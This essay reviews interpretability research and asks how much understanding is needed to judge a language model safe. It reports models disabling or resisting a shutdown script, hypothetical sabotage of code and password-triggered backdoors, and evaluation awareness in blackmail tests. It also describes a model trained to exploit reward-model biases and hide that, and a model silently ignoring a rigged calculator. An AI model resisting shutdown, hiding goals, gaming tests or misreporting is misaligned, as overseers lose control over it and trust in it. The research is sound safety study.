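If the weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product w = ab obeys

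dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

While w is close to zero, it hardly changes, even though the error is largest then. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. If w starts at 0.001, it reaches half of s after about 3.5 units of time when s is 1, and about 1.9 when s is 2. Larger networks of this kind can learn several patterns in the same way, the strongest first. We have explained, without describing any trained weights, why a network can seem to learn nothing for a long time and then improve suddenly.

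But such a theory doesn't replace an account of the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording's code is only 100 lines long partly because it leaves out the training data, which supply most of the information in a trained network. Similar training can also produce different procedures, such as the Clock and the Pizza. A good enough theory of learning might predict which one a network will acquire, but researchers would first have to describe both procedures. Simon and colleagues themselves expect the two fields to support each other.

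The learning level is the right one for questions about many networks, such as how much data a larger model needs or whether a change to the training method will make training unstable. It is much less useful for explaining why one trained model gave a particular answer.

### Car parts and combustion engines

In an online discussion, Bushnaq objected to the goal of describing every part of a network. He said he didn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, just as a seventeenth-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A list of every plate and cable would not help the scholar much, because he needs to know how a combustion engine works. Bushnaq wants an equivalent understanding of language models, good enough to sketch a program that can talk without having to train a model. He expects many of GPT-4's weights to store memorised facts and phrases. Researchers would need to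 know how the model stores and retrieves them, but not what most of them are.

One person replied that language models may have no equivalent of an engine. A short sketch might explain little, while an illuminating account might be tremendously complex. Researchers may then be unable to explain how GPT-4 talks unless they can explain almost any part of it accurately. Another reply, from someone who had worked on compact proofs, defended the detailed description. If the scholar already knew that sparks can form between pieces of metal and that petrol burns and expands, a frame-by-frame account of the moving car would eventually convince him that it could work. He would then only have to compress the account until it fitted in his head, which this reply equated with understanding it.

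The second reply is right that a principle has to account for the details, but it understates how hard it is to compress those details into a principle, which is the part researchers find hardest. Nanda and colleagues could read every weight in their network before they recognised the circles. The first reply may turn out to be right about much of a language model, but attribution graphs and the J-space have already revealed some steps short enough to state and test.

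Like ARC's hand-designed network, Bushnaq's program would show one way to do the task without showing that the trained network does it that way. To show that GPT-4 talks by the same method, researchers would have to use a restricted translation to find the program's variables in GPT-4, then check that interventions on them have the predicted effects.

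## How much understanding of an AI system is enough to judge it safe?

A company about to release a language model has to decide whether the model is likely to deceive people or sabotage their work, even though no one has yet explained how the model produces language. Researchers who study the model's internal workings can help, but how much they need to understand depends on what the company wants to know.

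### Four questions about one fault

Suppose a company fears that its model sometimes puts security holes into code on purpose. Checking for a suspected fault like this is the easiest job. Researchers need only find a signal inside the model that tends to accompany deliberate sabotage, and they don't need to know how the model computes it. If the signal gives a false alarm, they can find out by reading the code.

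If the model has put a security hole in an important program, the company needs to know whether the model was confused or acting deliberately, because the remedies differ. An explanation is deep enough if it can distinguish the two, which sometimes requires no internal evidence. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown did, it always complied. Some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

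It is much harder to show that the model will never sabotage code, whatever anyone types. If it passes all of 3,000 tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 times, but only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. A model might also misbehave only when it sees a password. Testers would be very unlikely to guess a password of ten letters, because there are about 140 trillion possibilities. To rule this out, researchers would need an argument that covers every input, and any part of the network they had not explained might be the part that responds to the password. Gross and colleagues found that such arguments took a lot of computation even for a network with one layer.

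The company may also want to know whether its sabotage detector will work on next year's model. This calls for a deeper explanation, because the regularity the detector relies on may not hold in a new model. Researchers would have to know why the detector works and whether training could change that, but they would not have to explain the rest of the model.

### Is complete understanding worth attempting?

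Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse circuits, defends ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of a network. He compares it to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers inspect a program while it runs. A programmer who only prints a few values learns a little from each experiment and may be misled. With a debugger, she may suddenly notice several false assumptions she didn't know she was making. Similarly, an honest model and one only pretending to be honest might behave identically in every test, but they should differ inside.

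Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from present ones. If we know why a safety method works, we are more likely to choose one that will keep working, or to notice before it fails. He compares using methods that work for unknown reasons to changing the settings of broken software until it happens to run. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* adds that complete understanding might give us guarantees, for instance that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what less ambitious work could offer instead.

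One commenter replied to Gao by asking what "complete understanding" means. If it means that one person could answer any question about the model, it seems unattainable, because models contain more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. Perhaps the person would only have to look up the details relevant to each question. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturned it, which would again require all the details. They might settle for arguments that are good but not certain, but these are also difficult to make, because some parts of a network compensate for damage to others or work against the answer the network gives. The commenter also doubted that the goal should still be called ambitious once it had been weakened this much.

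The point about hidden structure is a strong objection to guarantees, but Gao's debugger does not depend on them. To tell an honest model from one that is only pretending to be honest, researchers have to find and understand the places where the two would differ. Gao's team predicted new errors from a circuit for closing brackets without explaining the rest of the network. His arguments support explaining some parts of a network very deeply better than they support explaining all of it.

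### Measuring progress by useful tasks

Neel Nanda, lead author on the study that found a network adding by rotation, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that has given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. The team instead pursues pragmatic interpretability, which seeks whatever understanding solves a stated, testable problem. It recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. They then pick a "proxy task", a related problem they can study on current models, and try the simplest methods first.

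The team's experience with sparse autoencoders led it to this view. For much of 2024 it tried to make the autoencoders more accurate without knowing how much accuracy anyone needed. It learned more by using them. The researchers had expected classifiers built from sparse features to handle unfamiliar text better than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's raw activity, but they mostly did not. A study of detecting personal information found an advantage for the autoencoders, though they did worse on the English-only data. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

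One critic calls this approach a trap. A method can improve a score without helping us understand how a model works, and vice versa. Scores are easier to compare, so researchers may drop any work that doesn't raise them. Interpretability then has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and ignore the model's interior, and nobody has time to pursue understanding for its own sake.

Google DeepMind accepts part of this criticism. It warns that a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but would miss a model that deceived people strategically. But it points out that a proxy task can test understanding, such as predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving someone, or trying to discover a goal that another team has secretly trained into a model. This answers the criticism only if researchers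 choose such tasks. A higher score on realistic examples may be enough for finding a known fault, but it is much weaker evidence that the method will work on a different kind of model.

Another reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would show whether they have found anything. Two weeks is a short time to develop a theory like Newton's, but the team allows researchers to continue if they do so deliberately.

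### Working from the top down

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wants to start with larger patterns in AI models. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he compares the models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph, because if they could, the model might not have needed to be so large. He prefers representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them.

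Hendrycks also argues that a short explanation leaves out rare and unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rule out a fault, but it also applies to his own approach. A pattern that tracks honesty in ordinary conversations may not track it in rare, dangerous ones. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because they have good evidence that these make little difference to tomorrow's weather, but nobody has comparable evidence that a model's dishonesty depends only on its large-scale patterns.

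He adds that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts lists discoveries that helped engineers build better networks, including an image classifier that was the best on a standard test in 2013. His examples show that studying a network's interior can be useful, but most concern performance rather than safety.

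### Letting another AI do the understanding

Jacob Steinhardt, in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025), thinks each side is partly right. Pragmatic researchers test their work against real behaviour, and ambitious ones recognise that networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. He proposes training an AI assistant to understand the model for us:

1. Choose a task that an assistant could do well only by learning something about the model's internal structure, such as predicting what will happen when researchers change certain neurons.
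2. Train the assistant on a very large number of examples.
3. Make it express what it has learned in a form that people can use.

His team's Predictive Concept Decoder has two parts. An encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list of active concepts. A decoder receives only this list. It first uses the list to predict the model's output and, after more training, to answer people's questions. The list prevents the decoder from using information that people cannot inspect.

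This would answer the complaint that no person can hold all the detail, but we would have to trust the assistant. Steinhardt suggests rewarding it for claims that people can test, or for how well people perform with its help. This should work for a claim that switching off certain neurons will stop a behaviour, since researchers can switch them off and see. But no single experiment can test a claim that the model has no hidden goal. We would have to rely on the assistant's record with other models, and a new model might differ from all of them.

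### A model that recognised its tests

The most discussed use of internal methods in an actual safety assessment concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Anthropic tests its models with invented scenarios. In one, a model reads emails saying that an engineer is going to replace it and is having an affair, and the test is whether the model will blackmail him. When Anthropic gave its existing tests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour that goes against what its developers intend) had fallen to zero, but the model often said that it seemed to be in a test.

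The researchers tried to suppress this recognition by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activity while it runs. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes two sources for the patterns. Some were sparse autoencoder features that had become more active during training. Others came from pairs of prompts, such as one that described a scenario as real and one that described it as fiction, with the activity for one prompt subtracted from the activity for the other.

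Steering made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often, and the model sometimes behaved worse. Google DeepMind puts the rate of misaligned behaviour after steering at roughly 8 per cent. The best pattern came from a single pair of prompts, and the sparse autoencoder did not improve on it.

We should not read 8 per cent as the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The pattern might contain something besides the idea of a test, and that might make the model behave worse. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says it is important to check. Jack Lindsey, who led the work, found that several patterns stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the result depends on which pattern the researchers choose. The scenarios were also artificial.

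The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report on the model, acknowledges that the researchers did not know how the recognition affected behaviour. They suggested that it might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The features they had identified accounted for only a small part of the variation in whether the model misbehaved. Even after steering, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models, and usually better.

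This shallow understanding was enough to reveal that the tests had made the model look safer than they could show it to be, but not to predict how it would behave in real use. Anthropic says that even a perfect understanding of the model's behaviour in contrived tests probably would not be enough for that. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness. Anthropic's later report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, withholds full results for three families of scenarios, including blackmail, because that model also recognised them as tests.

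### Translating activations into words

Steering requires researchers to suspect something first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic has used to look for problems nobody has named. It uses two more copies of the language model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation pattern from a middle or late layer and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to recreate the pattern. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that helps the reconstructor, and the researchers score the pair by

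1 − (average squared error of the recreated patterns) ÷ (average squared distance of the original patterns from their mean).

A score of 1 means the pattern was recreated perfectly, and 0 means the result was no better than always guessing the average pattern. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and this usually gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text still misses at least a fifth of the variation.

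The two copies could score well by developing a private code, in which the text doesn't mean what it seems to mean. To check for this, the researchers reordered the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method helped explain several failures in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbaliser's text mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which suggested the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected bad training examples, and later found some with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

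In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this account. Deception appeared in the text only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

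They also used the method to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not put into words. For each transcript, they translated the activity at 50 random points in the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 texts indicated a test. An error in one text per 1,000 would therefore flag about 5 per cent of transcripts, so the results must be compared with ordinary use. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

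More realistic wording generally lowered the rate, and steering towards or away from the idea of a test changed it in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the method detects something related to evaluation awareness, but the rates are useful mainly for comparison. In the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number where the model openly said it was in a test, partly because 50 points are a small sample of a long response.

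A harder trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find it without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed features for individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

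The result has limits. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did well without any tool for inspecting the model's internals. Natural language autoencoders did not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced text that no longer mentioned reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, though they checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports.

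The greatest weakness is that the verbaliser makes things up. It often makes false statements about the text the model is reading, and further training did not make them noticeably more accurate. Claims about general themes, and claims that recur at several points, are more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no such check on what the verbaliser writes about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it could infer things that are not in the activation, and researchers cannot tell which part of the activation produced a given sentence. The subtitle of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", sounds more certain than this evidence allows.

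The method also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so translating all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. And it may miss information that a model cannot express in text, such as the trigger for a planted fault.

### Will interpretability detect most problems by 2027?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out what he hoped such methods would achieve. He argued that outward behaviour is poor evidence about deceit because a deceitful model would try to look honest. He wanted a check-up, like a brain scan, that would be likely to find a wide range of problems, and he bet strongly that researchers would have one within five to ten years. He also set Anthropic the goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

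Anthropic has made progress towards this goal. In 2025 its researchers used internal methods to show that a set of safety tests had become misleading, and in 2026 they traced several unexpected behaviours to likely causes. But these successes mostly concern the first two questions, about finding a fault and explaining a failure. To show that a method reliably detects most problems, researchers would have to know how many it misses. They can measure this for faults they have planted, but those may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves. On the evidence published up to May 2026, the goal is some way off, though Amodei's longer forecast could still be right.

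Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that the errors in present tools prevent very confident conclusions, even about models that are not deceptive. He would use interpretability as one safeguard among several.

An internal method doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth adding to behavioural tests, as long as it doesn't fail for the same reason they do. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an internal audit would find such a goal 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 4/(4 + 90), or about 4.3 per cent. If an equally good behavioural test also finds nothing, it falls to about 1.7 per cent, provided that the two tests'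 misses are independent. Adding more behavioural tests may help very little, because a model that recognises such tests can pass them all.
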